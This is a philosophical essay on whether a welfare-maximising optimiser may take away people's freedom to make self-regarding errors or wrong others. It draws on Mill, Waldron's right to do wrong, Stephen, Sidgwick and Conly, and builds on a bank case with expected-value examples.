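# Should an Optimiser That Maximises Welfare Leave People Free to Make Errors?

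## The question and the ideas it rests on

The freedom to err is the freedom to make choices that one ought not to make, such as gambling away one's savings or breaking a promise. Moral and political philosophers disagree about how much of this freedom people should keep when someone else could choose better for them. One side holds that freedom must cover bad choices to protect anything. Utilitarians, who judge actions and policies by how much happiness they produce, can reply that these choices are mistakes and wrongs, so the best policy would remove them.

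Suppose a forty-year-old woman is about to put most of her savings into a friend's restaurant. She is sober and of sound mind, and nobody depends on her income. She has not asked to see the restaurant's accounts. Her bank holds them, and anyone who reads them can tell that the restaurant will almost certainly close within the year and she will lose her money. Setting aside the friend's privacy, the bank could phone to warn her, or it could let the transfer fail with a routine error message. The friend needs the money by Friday, so a failed transfer would stop the investment, and the woman would never learn that the bank had intervened.

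The last chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) describes a similar case. A man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could justifiably seize him and turn him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the danger is not certain, Mill thought the bystander should only warn him, since nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. The restaurant case fits neither version exactly, because the loss is close to certain but there is plenty of time for a warning. She may also have reasons for going ahead that no set of accounts would show.

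### What an optimiser is

An optimiser is any agent or policy that picks the available option with the highest expected value on some objective. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a thriving restaurant would be worth 100 to the woman, losing the money would be worth −50, and staying out would be worth 0. If, judging by the accounts, the restaurant has a one in twenty chance of success, investing has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 50, or −42.5, so blocking the transfer is better than letting it through. Investing has the higher expected value only if the chance of success is greater than one in three.

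The definition covers people as well as machines. A legislator who caps the share of savings that people may put into one business, a planner at a pension fund and a program that screens a bank's payments all meet it if they choose by expected value. Utilitarians have always evaluated institutions as well as single acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Jeremy Bentham and his circle applied the principle of utility to the design of laws and governments. On the usual reading of Bentham, one should choose the option with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain across everyone affected.

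Bentham did not think people should run this calculation all the time. It takes effort and is often unreliable, and people are sometimes happier when nobody aims at happiness directly. Utility was his standard for right conduct, and it leaves open how to meet that standard. An optimiser may therefore leave people alone, since that is one of its options.

An optimiser's objective matters as much as how well it calculates. A bank that maximised its own fees might approve the transfer. Bentham had a similar worry about rulers, who he thought would pursue their own interests unless they had to answer to the people they governed. The dispute over the freedom to err is about an optimiser that does not raise this worry, because its objective really is the welfare of the people it acts on.

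### Welfare, and what counts as an error

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good and good for its recipients without necessarily being good for the giver. Welfarism is the view that outcomes and policies should be judged only by the welfare they produce. Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three kinds, and these disagree about which choices are errors.

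Hedonists take welfare to be the balance of pleasure over pain. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard test of their view. The machine would give a person whatever experiences she most valued, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of her life, and she would not know that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. But a hedonist seems bound to say that refusing would be a mistake if life on the machine would be more pleasant.

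Desire theorists take welfare to consist in getting what one wants. Economists came to favour this account because choices are easier to observe than pleasure is to measure. But if choices alone settle what people prefer, nobody ever makes a mistake, because whatever a person picks is what she wanted. A theorist can leave room for error by counting satisfied desires over a whole life, but Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug raises a problem for this approach. The drug gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, which can always be satisfied because the drug is free and never runs out. If more satisfied desires always make for a better life, refusing the drug is an error. One repair is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, which implies that taking the drug is the error.

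Even that repair has trouble with the case of a young monk, an orphan who has lived in a monastery from an early age. He is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener, has no idea what either would be like, and stays. His choice is a good one judged by the desires he has, but it may be a bad one judged by the desires he would have if he knew the facts.

The third kind of account lists goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that make a life better for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. John Rawls's example of the grass-counter shows how it differs from the most refined desire theory. She is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. If her desire is informed, a desire theorist has no ground for calling her life an error, but someone whose list includes achievement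 does. Critics call such lists élitist because they allow this judgement, and some philosophers compromise by counting the listed goods only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

So the bank knows about the money but not yet about her welfare. She might love the year before the closure, or want to have tried with this friend more than she wants the savings. To make the investment a mistake on every account of welfare, we can assume that the year is miserable, she comes to wish she had never started, and the friendship does not survive. Even then, calling it a mistake does not settle what anyone may do about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can consistently hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and still strictly oppose interfering with their lives for their own good.

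### Errors and wrongs to others

The woman's choice is a self-regarding error, meaning that it makes her own life go worse than another available choice would. A wrong to others is a choice that harms or wrongs someone other than the chooser. Mill drew the classic line between the two in *On Liberty*. His harm principle permits society to use power over a competent adult, against that person's will, only to protect other people from harm. Mill wrote that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Others may reason or plead with the person but may not compel them, and Mill counted the pressure of public opinion as compulsion, along with legal penalties. He did not apply the principle to children or, in a passage that reads badly now, to whole societies he thought backward.

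Under Mill's principle, harm to others is necessary to justify interference but not sufficient. Whoever wins a competitive examination leaves the losers worse off, but Mill saw no case for interfering unless the winner had used fraud, treachery or force. He also accepted that self-regarding conduct can affect other people. He defined it as conduct that affects the person directly and in the first instance, or that affects others only with their free and undeceived consent. The friend who takes the woman's money consents, so Mill would treat the investment as her own affair. If she had children and failed to support them, he would have let the law force her to do so.

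An optimiser that aims at everyone's welfare has reason to prevent both choices that harm the chooser and choices that harm other people. The arguments for not intervening may not cover both kinds, though. A defence of a woman's right to lose her own savings does little to justify letting a burglar steal.

### Two senses of freedom

In one sense, a person is free to the extent that she has options. Her option set is the range of alternatives she can actually choose between, and it includes the investment until the bank blocks the transfer. In another sense, she is free when others have a duty not to interfere with her. A person can be free in one sense but not the other. A burglar who finds a door unlocked has the option of stealing but no right to steal. After the error message, the woman no longer has the option of making the investment, but if she had a right to make it, she still has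 that right, and the bank has violated it.

Isaiah Berlin's question about what he called negative liberty covers both senses. *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes him asking about the area within which a person "is or should be left" to act without interference. "Is" concerns her options, and "should be" concerns what others owe her. Negative liberty includes every option open to her, even those she doesn't want. If only the options she wanted counted, a slave who had stopped wanting anything beyond what he was allowed to do would be free.

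Berlin contrasted negative liberty with positive liberty, which is control over one's own life. A smoker who drives to the tobacconist and misses an important train lacks control in this sense, even though nobody stopped her from driving to the station. This idea is appealing, but it would let the bank claim that blocking the transfer freed the woman's prudent self from her reckless one. Berlin feared that rulers would use this argument to bully people in the name of their real selves. The dispute is easier to follow if "freedom" keeps its negative meaning, so that blocking the transfer takes away some of the woman's freedom, whatever good it does.

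A person is free to err when options that she ought not to take are open to her and a right protects them from interference. Mill's liberty comes close to this freedom because it extends to conduct that other people think "foolish, perverse, or wrong", as Ten (2009) sets out in *Mill's On Liberty*. Jeremy Waldron, writing after Mill, defended a right to do what actually is wrong.

### Paternalism, hard and soft

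Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: an act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the agent does it without that person's consent, and the agent does it only in the belief that it will make the person better off. The bank meets the second condition even when it prevents a choice silently, because a person who never learns of an interference has not consented to it, even though she has not refused it. The first condition is harder to apply. For example, philosophers can disagree about whether a wife limits her husband's liberty at all if she hides her sleeping pills because he might kill himself.

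A hard intervention prevents an error by removing the option, while a soft intervention discourages it through information or presentation and leaves every option open. The fake error message is hard and the phone call is soft. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's "nudges" are the best-known soft interventions. They define a nudge as something that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentive". For example, a cafeteria can put fruit at eye level, or an employer can enrol staff in a pension plan they are free to leave.

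Some measures fall between hard and soft. Mill was content for sellers to label poisons, since no buyer can wish not to know that a drug is dangerous. He objected to taxing drink to make it harder to get, because such a tax differs from a ban only in degree and amounts to a ban for anyone who cannot pay it. Whether a measure is secret is a separate question, since a ban can be public and a nudge can work on people who never notice it.

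The words "hard" and "soft" also have a second use in this literature. A "soft paternalist" in this second sense would interfere only to make sure that a person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. Someone with this view might well approve of an intervention that is hard in the first sense, such as holding a man back from a bridge until he understands that it is unsafe.

### Means, part or limit

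The woman's freedom might matter to an optimiser whose objective is her welfare because it is a means to that welfare. People usually know their own circumstances better than officials do and care more about how their lives turn out, so letting them choose tends to produce better lives. In *Mill on liberty of action*, class notes from Pomona College in 2014, Michael Green presents Mill's case as the claim that government would choose worse than individuals, which does not require that individuals choose well.

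Freedom might instead be part of welfare. If running one's own life belongs on the list of goods, the woman loses something when the bank decides for her, even if it decides correctly, and that loss counts towards the total. If the loss is 10, blocking the transfer scores −10 and letting it through scores −42.5, so the bank should still block it. If the loss is 60, the bank should leave her alone.

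Freedom might instead be a limit on the pursuit of welfare. Philosophers call such a limit a side constraint. It restricts what anyone may do to achieve a goal, and is not itself part of the goal. The optimiser would rule out the fake error message before comparing the welfare its options produce, then choose the best of those that remain, which here is probably the phone call. Kantians, who hold that one must always respect other people's rational agency, object to paternalism in this way. On their view, overruling a competent adult treats her merely as a means to her own good.

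The view that freedom is a part of welfare is easy to confuse with the view that it is a limit on how welfare may be pursued, because defenders of both call autonomy valuable in itself. The views differ on whether an optimiser may restrict freedom to prevent a larger loss of it. If freedom is a part of welfare, the optimiser may do so whenever this increases welfare overall, but a strict limit forbids it. Mill, for example, held that the law should not enforce a contract by which a person sells himself into slavery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets his argument as restricting autonomy now to protect more of it later.

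Mill's text has traces of all three. He wrote that a person's good is "on the whole best provided for" by letting him choose his own means to it. He titled a chapter "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being". He also wrote that a person's independence is absolute "of right" in what concerns only himself, though he disclaimed any appeal to abstract right and rested his case on utility. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), found two arguments in Mill, one utilitarian and one from the absolute value of free choice, and held that the utilitarian one supports only a presumption against interference. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) similarly divides the liberal case into the claim that paternalism does more harm than good in the long run and the claim that it violates a right whatever its consequences.

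Suppose that the optimiser does know best. If freedom is only a means to welfare, the reason for letting people make the error no longer applies. If freedom is a part of welfare, the optimiser should prevent the error whenever the gain is larger than the value of the freedom lost. If freedom is a limit on what the optimiser may do, it may not remove the option, however much better it knows.

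## Why a freedom that covers only good choices protects little

A legislator who protected only people's freedom to choose well, hoping to avoid the conflict between freedom and welfare, would give the woman nothing she did not already have. She could put her savings into any sound business she liked, but the bank never wanted to stop her from doing that, and it could still stop any transfer that was a mistake.

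The reasoning behind this has three premises:

1. Protection from interference makes a difference only when someone would otherwise interfere.
2. An optimiser interferes only when a person is about to take an option that is worse than another one open to her.
3. If the optimiser is always right, every choice it would interfere with is an error or a wrong.

Together they imply that a freedom that excludes errors and wrongs never stops such an optimiser from doing anything.

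The argument rules out only the legislator's compromise of promising people freedom and then withholding it whenever it would make a difference. It does not show that people should be free to make errors. A utilitarian can accept the argument and conclude that freedom is not worth protecting against an optimiser this good.

A freedom that covers only good choices gives people some protection against real officials, who make mistakes. If an official wrongly thinks that a restaurant will fail, he may not legally block an investment in it. But somebody has to decide whether the investment was good. If the official decides, he will find that it was bad, since that is why he blocked it. If a court decides, the protection depends on how well the court can judge a restaurant's prospects.

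### Ties and choices that nobody can rank

The third premise is the weakest, because a choice can lower total welfare without being an error or a wrong. Suppose two flats would suit the woman equally well, and she picks the one that would have given another tenant a slightly shorter journey to work. An optimiser that counted everyone's welfare would give her the other flat. But she has made no self-regarding error, and few people would say that she has wronged the other tenant, so a freedom to choose well would protect her choice. An act utilitarian, who thinks that each act should produce as much welfare as possible, would call her choice wrong, and on that view the third premise holds. The limited freedom therefore protects fewer choices if morality demands more of people.

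If her choice of flat made no difference to anyone else, the optimiser would have no reason to interfere and she would need no protection. Exact ties like this are probably rare. More often, two options are so different that neither is better. Wright (2009), in *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses*, mentions someone who defies expectations and becomes a philosopher instead of joining the family business. If the two lives were exactly tied, an extra £1,000 a year from the business would make it the better choice and philosophy an error. That seems absurd, so the two lives are probably not tied but hard or impossible to rank.

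An optimiser that gives every option a number cannot represent this, because one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. It would treat the £1,000 as decisive and steer her into the business. A freedom that covers only good choices would protect her from that, but she would need it only because the optimiser had misjudged how the two lives compare. An optimiser that recognised that neither life was better for her would have no reason based on her own welfare to prefer one.

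Some of the largest choices in a life, such as having a child, are transformative, meaning that they change what a person values as well as what she knows. If she would be glad of her life whichever way she chose, an optimiser may have no neutral basis for calling either choice the error. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* discusses Akhlaghi's proposal (2023) that people have a moral right to discover who they will become by making such choices. That right is wider than a freedom to choose well, since it does not depend on the choice turning out for the best.

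### How someone can have a right to do wrong

None of this helps the woman with the restaurant. Her investment is a mistake on every account of welfare, so she needs a freedom that covers mistakes. A freedom to make immoral choices, not just foolish ones, can sound like a contradiction. William Godwin, an early utilitarian, thought no claim could be more absurd than that people have a right to do wrong. Abraham Lincoln argued in 1858 that if slavery is wrong, nobody can have a right to it. Laitinen (2012) cites both men in the Finnish article *Oikeus toimia väärin?* ("A Right to Act Wrongly?") before defending the right they rejected.

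The best-known defence is Jeremy Waldron's "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981). In one of his examples, a lottery winner spends the money on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to charity. In others, a campaign worker manipulates simple-minded voters and a man is rude in a railway carriage. Waldron thought that all of them act wrongly but have a right to do so without interference. The basic idea is much older. Mautner (1993) found it in the work of Francis Hutcheson, who taught moral philosophy at Glasgow from 1730.

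The apparent contradiction comes from confusing two things that the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld separated. A person has a permission to do something if she has no duty not to do it. She has a claim against interference if other people have a duty not to stop her. Calling the lottery winner's spending wrong denies that she has the permission, while saying she has a right to spend the money means that she has the claim. Both can be true because the claim only limits what other people may do to her. Laitinen compares this with his right to smash his own stereo, which neither gives him a reason to smash it nor makes doing so less stupid.

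Waldron's examples fall under ordinary rights, such as property and free speech, which cover some wrong acts along with many good ones. He was not proposing a separate, general right to do wrong. As Wright points out, such a right would defeat itself, because interfering with someone's rights is wrong, so the right would protect the interference too.

The right may also protect less than the word "right" suggests. Class notes on Waldron from Pomona College record a student's objection that he shows only that people have a right against some kinds of interference. She argued that a racist speaker may have a right not to be bludgeoned, but others are free to talk over him, so he has no right to succeed in saying racist things. Barilan, of Tel Aviv University, similarly holds that competent people who make immoral or irrational choices can claim only the negative liberty to be left alone. The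 bank could respect a right of this kind and still phone the woman three times before Friday.

Atkins and Nance (2015), in *Defending the Suberogatory*, think that there is always a reason to prevent a forbidden act, although stronger reasons may outweigh it. They are responding to Hallie Liberto, who drew on Waldron to describe a class of "mere wrongs", such as insulting an obese child. She thinks that onlookers have a moral reason not to cover the speaker's mouth and may have no reason at all to stop him. Atkins and Nance find it hard to take seriously the idea that such an act is forbidden if nobody has a reason to prevent it. Waldron can accept their view, because a duty not to interfere could outweigh the reason to prevent the act. But an optimiser would then have some reason to prevent every wrong, and the right to do wrong would hold only as long as the duty outweighed that reason.

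### Whether rights must cover wrong acts

So far, Waldron has claimed only that there can be rights to do wrong. The Pomona College notes distinguish this from a stronger claim in his last section, that the nature of rights means there must be such rights. Only the stronger claim threatens the legislator's compromise.

Waldron sorted acts into those that are morally required, morally prohibited and morally unimportant. If rights covered no prohibited acts, a mourner who is morally required to behave respectfully at a funeral would have a right only to do that, because every alternative is prohibited. Rights would protect a real choice only among morally unimportant acts, which Waldron thought would leave just "the banalities and trivia of human life". Yet people value their rights over politics, public speech, intimate relationships and work because these choices shape who they are. He concluded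 that rights that protect choices in these areas must protect some wrong ones.

William Galston replied in 1983 that Waldron had confused what is permissible with what is trivial, and Andrew Cohen made the same objection in 1997. The would-be philosopher's case supports them, because morality does not tell her which career to choose, yet the choice is not trivial. Wright adds that Waldron's classification has no place for acts that are good but optional, such as being polite to strangers. Waldron counts every act there is moral reason to do as required, but he does not count every act there is moral reason to avoid as strictly forbidden. According to Wright, Waldron's conclusion comes from that imbalance.

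If some good acts are optional, permissible choices can differ morally. A lottery winner might give away a tenth of her money or half of it, showing a different character each way, without doing wrong. Jorgensen (2017), in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, argues on these grounds that people can make morally significant choices and develop their characters without any right to do wrong. Enoch (2002), in *A right to violate one's duty*, thinks that taking moral rights seriously means accepting that they protect some wrong acts, but he doubts Waldron's lottery example. On his view, the winner who gives nothing does less than the best she could, but that does not make her choice wrong. Waldron can answer that she need not give to every cause, but that never giving anything to anyone would be wrong.

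These replies seriously weaken the claim about trivia. They also give the legislator's limited freedom something to protect. If the winner may keep money that would do more good elsewhere, a freedom to do what is permissible stops an optimiser from taking it. An act utilitarian would deny that she may keep it, so Enoch's point does not affect his view.

Waldron's argument works better for self-regarding errors than for the moral wrongs he had in mind. Morality may have a category of acts that are good but optional, whereas welfare has nothing similar. Taking the second-best job is a self-regarding error, as is taking the worst one. A freedom that excluded all such errors would let the woman take only the best job, the best flat and the best investment. She would have a choice only where her options were tied or could not be ranked. That could still be a lot of freedom if the options in most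 of life's important choices cannot be ranked, but it would be very little if an optimiser can rank them.

Waldron's own answer to Galston, also from 1983, relied less on how many options would be left. He argued that an autonomous life would lose its value, or become impossible, if other people imposed standards of right and wrong on it. He thought living successfully by a worthy ideal has a special value, but not when the success comes from outside coercion. This counts against an infallible optimiser as much as a clumsy one, because Waldron objects to imposing standards on people even when the standards are right.

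Herstein (2012), in *Defending the Right to Do Wrong*, argues that people can decide for themselves whether to be virtuous or vicious only if they have a protected choice between doing right and doing wrong. (John Harris calls the ability to choose wrongly the "freedom to fall".) Herstein concedes that in some circumstances people have enough worthwhile permissible options to live autonomously without wrong ones. Robert George, drawing on Joseph Raz, objects that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of something good. Herstein answers that choosing good over evil is a different kind of choice from choosing among several goods.

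If he is right, an optimiser could not make up for the missing choice by offering more permissible careers or more charities to support. But he asks only for "a measure of protected choice", and he concedes that some objections make such rights less weighty and less common. An optimiser might satisfy him by leaving people free to be rude and stingy while preventing anything worse.

### When the optimiser settles the disagreement

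Some explanations of the right to do wrong depend on doubt about what is wrong or what interference will do. Jorgensen thinks people find the right intuitive because the risks of wrongly interfering and of holding back are unequal, which makes caution sensible. This reason for caution does not apply to an optimiser that never interferes wrongly.

Wright offers a similar defence of general rights. He argues that people are too fallible and biased to judge case by case whether stopping someone would help or damage her autonomy, so they do better to decide in advance on broad areas of choice where they won't interfere. He considers an observer who wants to stop someone from joining a racist march. The observer would have to know whether the marcher had a special reason to go, whether the march might change her mind, and whether being stopped would make her more extreme. Wright allows that an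 omniscient and benevolent God could know all this. He also concedes that an interference would be justified if it were certain to leave the person's autonomy unharmed and did not weaken people's habit of respecting rights.

Wright's second defence applies even when the interferer knows that an act is wrong. It starts from the liberal principle that any restriction on a person's freedom must be justifiable to that person. If the only reason for stopping a harmless act is that it is wrong, this reason cannot justify the restriction to her unless she knows that the act is wrong, so the optimiser's certainty is not enough. Wright is writing about moral wrongs, but the same test would rule out the fake error message, which gives the woman no reason to think that she is making a mistake.

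Oddly, this defence stops protecting the woman once the optimiser convinces her that the investment is a mistake. If she agreed on the phone but invested anyway, she could no longer complain that nobody had justified the interference to her. Wright accepts that his view makes it hard to defend a right to knowingly do wrong. Mill's bridge case supports the opposite conclusion. A bystander may seize the man because he doesn't know of the danger, and a man who knew the risk would have a stronger claim to cross.

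In *A Revision on Waldron's Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights*, Callaghan (2022) bases the right on disagreement. He replaces Waldron's three categories with two: acts whose morality people can reasonably dispute, and acts whose morality they cannot. Unquestionably permissible acts do not normally need a right against interference, for much the same reason that the woman needs no protection for her sound investments, and unquestionably impermissible acts do not get one. Rights therefore cover only the disputable acts, some of which may be wrong.

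Callaghan's rights could still apply even if an optimiser settled every moral dispute correctly, because it can be right without giving people good evidence that it is. Someone who cannot check its reasoning or its record may reasonably disagree with a correct answer, and on this account she would keep her right. She would lose it only when the optimiser's answer was beyond reasonable dispute.

### Small wrongs and serious harm

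Most of Waldron's critics could consistently let the woman lose her money. They think rights should protect permissible acts, and investing badly is foolish but not usually immoral. According to *Rights to Do Wrongs* (2023), a chapter of the book *Enforcing Morality*, liberty includes the right to make foolish choices but only some wrongful ones. The difference is that the woman bears the loss from her own bad investment, while someone else goes without when the lottery winner keeps everything.

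Gerhard Øverland (2007) doubts that an appeal to autonomy can protect even modest wrongs of the second kind. Either the winner may keep the money, he argues, or the harm to the poor is serious enough to make keeping it wrong. In that case the harm also outweighs her freedom on this one point, and others may step in. He makes an exception for special duties that people take on by choice, arguing that breaking one leaves the other person no worse off than if the relationship had never existed. Laitinen replies that a betrayed lover may well end up worse off than that.

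Laitinen thinks Øverland has overlooked a middle range of cases. Someone with food in the house finds a hungry stranger at the door. If the stranger is only slightly hungry, refusing him is not wrong, and if he is hungry enough, others may take the food for him. Laitinen argues that somewhere in between, the owner would be wrong to refuse but still has a right to do so.

A numerical example shows when an optimiser would recognise such a range. Suppose giving up the food lowers the owner's welfare by 5 units and raises the stranger's by 8. Refusing is then worse by 3. If taking the food by force lowers her welfare by a further 10 because she loses autonomy, the optimiser should leave her alone, since force would lower the total by 7. If the stranger would gain 30 instead of 8, it should take the food. The middle range covers gains to the stranger of between 5 and 15, and it disappears if losing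 autonomy does not lower the owner's welfare. Øverland's position amounts to denying that the loss of autonomy is ever large enough to matter once refusing is wrong.

Some of the apparent protection for small wrongs comes from limits on how people may prevent them. If killing a thief were the only way to stop him from taking a handkerchief, others would have to let him take it, but he would still have no right to steal it. A bank that can block a payment silently and at no cost does not need such drastic means, so this protection shrinks as an optimiser's methods improve.

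A right may also cover a few of the more serious wrongs to others. Many liberals think people have a right to racist speech, even though it can wrong the people it attacks. Laitinen's explanation is that free speech is valuable to democratic debate, so silencing one participant attacks the whole community that takes part. This right still has limits. In Wright's example, it covers marching with a racist group but not urging the marchers to burn down churches or synagogues.

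Most serious harms violate someone's rights, and Galston argued that nobody can have a right to do that. A right to burgle a house would cancel the owner's right to keep burglars out. The argument about diverging choices supports him, because the owner needs protection when someone else wants to do something different with her house. Nor can anyone have a right to own slaves. Laitinen concludes that Lincoln was correct to deny such a right, but because slavery is so grave a wrong, not because people never have a right to do wrong.

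## The utilitarian argument for removing the freedom to err

A utilitarian who concludes that the freedom to err is not worth protecting can argue from four premises:

1. Only welfare matters in judging a policy.
2. The optimiser chooses better than the person does.
3. Removing the worse option costs less than the errors it prevents.
4. Losing the choice is not itself a loss of welfare.

The conclusion is that the best policy removes the option.

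The drawbacks in premise 3 include enforcement and the resentment people feel when overruled. Premise 4 is about any loss that would remain without them, as when the bank stops the transfer and the woman never finds out.

Premise 1 is welfarism applied to policies. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), argues that utilitarianism is a better guide for public officials than for private conduct, where people need room to act from affection without calculating. So a legislator could use the argument without wanting citizens to think like utilitarians.

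### What the freedom costs

Suppose employees each have to pick one of two pension plans. The plan that suits an employee better is worth 100 to her and the other is worth 40, and which plan is better varies from person to person. Employees pick the better plan 80% of the time, so the expected value of letting them choose is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40, or 88. An optimiser that knows their finances picks the better plan 95% of the time, which gives 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40, or 97. If it removes the plan it thinks is worse for each employee, she is on average 9 better off than if she were free to choose.

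Some employees lose out despite that average. If the optimiser's mistakes are unrelated to the employees' own, it will give the better plan to 19 of the 20 people who would have chosen badly and the worse plan to 4 of the 80 who would have chosen well. The net gain is 15 people at 60 each, or 900 across all 100 employees. A utilitarian accepts this trade because the total is higher. But the four have a complaint against the optimiser that they would not have if they had made the mistake themselves.

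The gain from removing the choice is the person's error rate minus the optimiser's, multiplied by the difference in value between the options:

| Difference between the options | Person's error rate | Optimiser's error rate | Gain from removing the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 5% | 9 |
| 600 | 20% | 5% | 90 |
| 5 | 20% | 5% | 0.75 |
| 60 | 8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| 60 | 20% | 0% | 12 |
| 60 | 20% | 25% | −3 |

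The case for removing the freedom to err is strongest when the stakes are high and people often choose wrongly. When the options are nearly equal, even a little resentment lowers welfare more than the errors do. In the pension example, a perfect optimiser gains only 12, because it cannot prevent more errors than people make.

The formula treats every mistake as equally harmful. If employees lose 10 from each of their own mistakes and 400 from each of the optimiser's rare ones, they lose 2 on average when they choose for themselves and 20 when the optimiser chooses. Premise 2 must therefore mean that the optimiser's choices have a higher expected value, not just that they are right more often.

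The same calculation covers wrongs to others if it includes the victims' welfare. A burglary that raises the burglar's welfare by 10 and lowers the householder's by 70 lowers total welfare by 60. If a would-be burglar resists the temptation 80% of the time and an optimiser would stop him 95% of the time, removing the option again raises expected welfare by 9.

### Stephen's test for compulsion

James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer who later became a judge, used an argument of this kind against Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Stuart Warner explains in Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993) that Stephen valued liberty only as a means, chiefly to society's well-being. He thought asking whether liberty is good made no more sense than asking whether fire is good, because the answer depends on the circumstances.

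The Spectator's *Mr. Stephen on Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, a critical review from June 1873, quotes Stephen's test for when compulsion is bad. It is bad if its aim is bad, if it will not achieve a good aim, or if it will achieve a good aim but do too much harm. Forcing a man to commit murder has a bad aim. Punishing people for their religious opinions harshly enough to irritate them, but too mildly to deter them, would not work even if the aim were good. Spring-guns, which fire on anyone who trips them, may keep trespassers off a field, but they do far more harm than trespassing does. If compulsion avoids all these faults, Stephen wrote, "I do not understand how, upon utilitarian principles, the compulsion can be bad."

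This was awkward for Mill, who defended his harm principle on utilitarian grounds. The utilitarians who opposed paternalism had different reasons. Brandt (2024), in *British Utilitarianism and State Intervention*, finds that Bentham rejected most paternalistic measures because he expected them to fail. For example, Bentham thought that laws against high interest rates replaced a borrower's judgement with the judgement of a state that knew less about his finances. Mill would have rejected even many measures that worked, because he thought people stop developing when everything is done for them. Stephen could accept both points, since his test already takes into account whether compulsion works and what people lose by it.

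The Spectator's reviewer objected instead that a good act is worth much more when a person chooses it than when someone enforces it, and that the difference "leaves room for a considerable margin of evil chosen". In the pension example, leaving people free would be better only if enforcement reduced the better plan's value by more than about a tenth. But the reviewer believed that people live more to learn to be free than to be happy, so he was denying that only welfare matters. A utilitarian can use his point only if choosing for oneself makes one's life go better.

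His margin for evil did not extend to serious crimes, either. He wanted the criminal law to keep most people from even considering theft or murder, because he thought a society could not take up harder moral questions until it had settled those.

Stephen wanted limits on compulsion. He thought that law and public opinion should always respect privacy, and he compared regulating love or friendship to using tongs to remove a stray eyelash. Whoever tries it could blind the patient and would still fail to remove the lash. His objection here is that the tools are too clumsy, so it would not apply to an optimiser that could regulate such relationships effectively and without harm.

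### Sidgwick's presumption against interference

Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher and utilitarian, reviewed Stephen's book in 1873. His review was largely unflattering, although it credited Stephen with finding the right arguments against *On Liberty*. In *The Elements of Politics* (1891), Sidgwick took general happiness as the ultimate test of law and listed the usual reasons against what he called "paternal" interference. People generally know their own interests better than government does and care about them more. Coercion annoys them and weakens their self-reliance by depriving them of the lessons of experience. Paternal laws are also easy to evade, because the people they are meant to benefit want to break them. Such laws also cost money, take up statesmen's time and give government a dangerous amount of power.

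Sidgwick thought these reasons still left room for some paternalism. He called the principle that people are the best guardians of their own welfare a "rough induction from our ordinary experience of human life". He thought it put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to interfere, but that no one had shown it to be even approximately universal. If evidence showed that large numbers of people ruin themselves through gambling or opium, or that workers knowingly run risks they could easily avoid, he thought it would be unreasonable to leave them alone because of a general presumption.

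Even then, he wanted government to use as little coercion as necessary. It could punish people for selling lottery tickets but not for buying them. He would not have banned patients from consulting quack doctors, because a sick man who believed in the quack would think the government was keeping him from getting well. Instead, the state could certify trained doctors, award damages against untrained ones for gross incompetence, and refuse uncertified doctors the legal right to collect fees. This would make it harder for quacks to earn a living while leaving patients free to see them.

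Several of Sidgwick's reasons weaken if the optimiser is good enough. Once it chooses better than people do, the claim that they know best is no longer a reason to leave them alone. Evasion is not a problem for a bank that can stop a payment. But the worry about self-reliance may grow as the optimiser improves. If the bank silently catches every bad investment, the woman never learns to ask for the accounts, and she will be worse prepared for choices the bank doesn't control. The political danger also grows, because people would have good reason to hand more of their decisions to the same optimiser.

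### Conly and the evidence on predictable mistakes

Sidgwick asked for evidence, and the philosopher Sarah Conly thinks that psychologists and economists have since provided it. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that governments should ban cigarettes and trans fats, limit restaurant portions, make people save more and control how much debt they can run up. In one of her examples, a man is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, and he does not believe the person who tells him otherwise. Conly would grab his arm, and she expects readers to agree. She argues that many everyday choices also result from errors in thinking, and that people would be much better off if someone stopped them from making those choices.

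Conly sees no clear line between people who are informed and people who are not. Many motorcyclists who ride without a helmet know the statistics but only "sort of know" what a serious injury would be like. So she judges interference only by whether it does more good than harm, as Stephen did, and holds that no area of choice is off limits in principle.

Conly's evidence covers several kinds of mistake. Patients are more likely to choose a medical procedure if it is described as having a 20% chance of success than if it is described as having an 80% chance of failure. People think they are less likely than others to suffer misfortunes, even random ones like being struck by lightning. Smokers may reason that because the first ten cigarettes did them no harm, ten years of smoking won't either. Conly also cites a 2001 study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea of 401(k) plans, American workplace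 retirement accounts. Employees tend to stay in the plan if they are enrolled automatically, but not to join if they have to ask, even though joining is easy. Conly attributes this to procrastination.

The finding about medical procedures is good evidence of error because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of what is good for the patient. The two descriptions state the same facts, so a patient who would accept the procedure under one description and refuse it under the other must be making a mistake. But the finding does not show which answer is the mistake, and a regulator would have to know that before removing an option.

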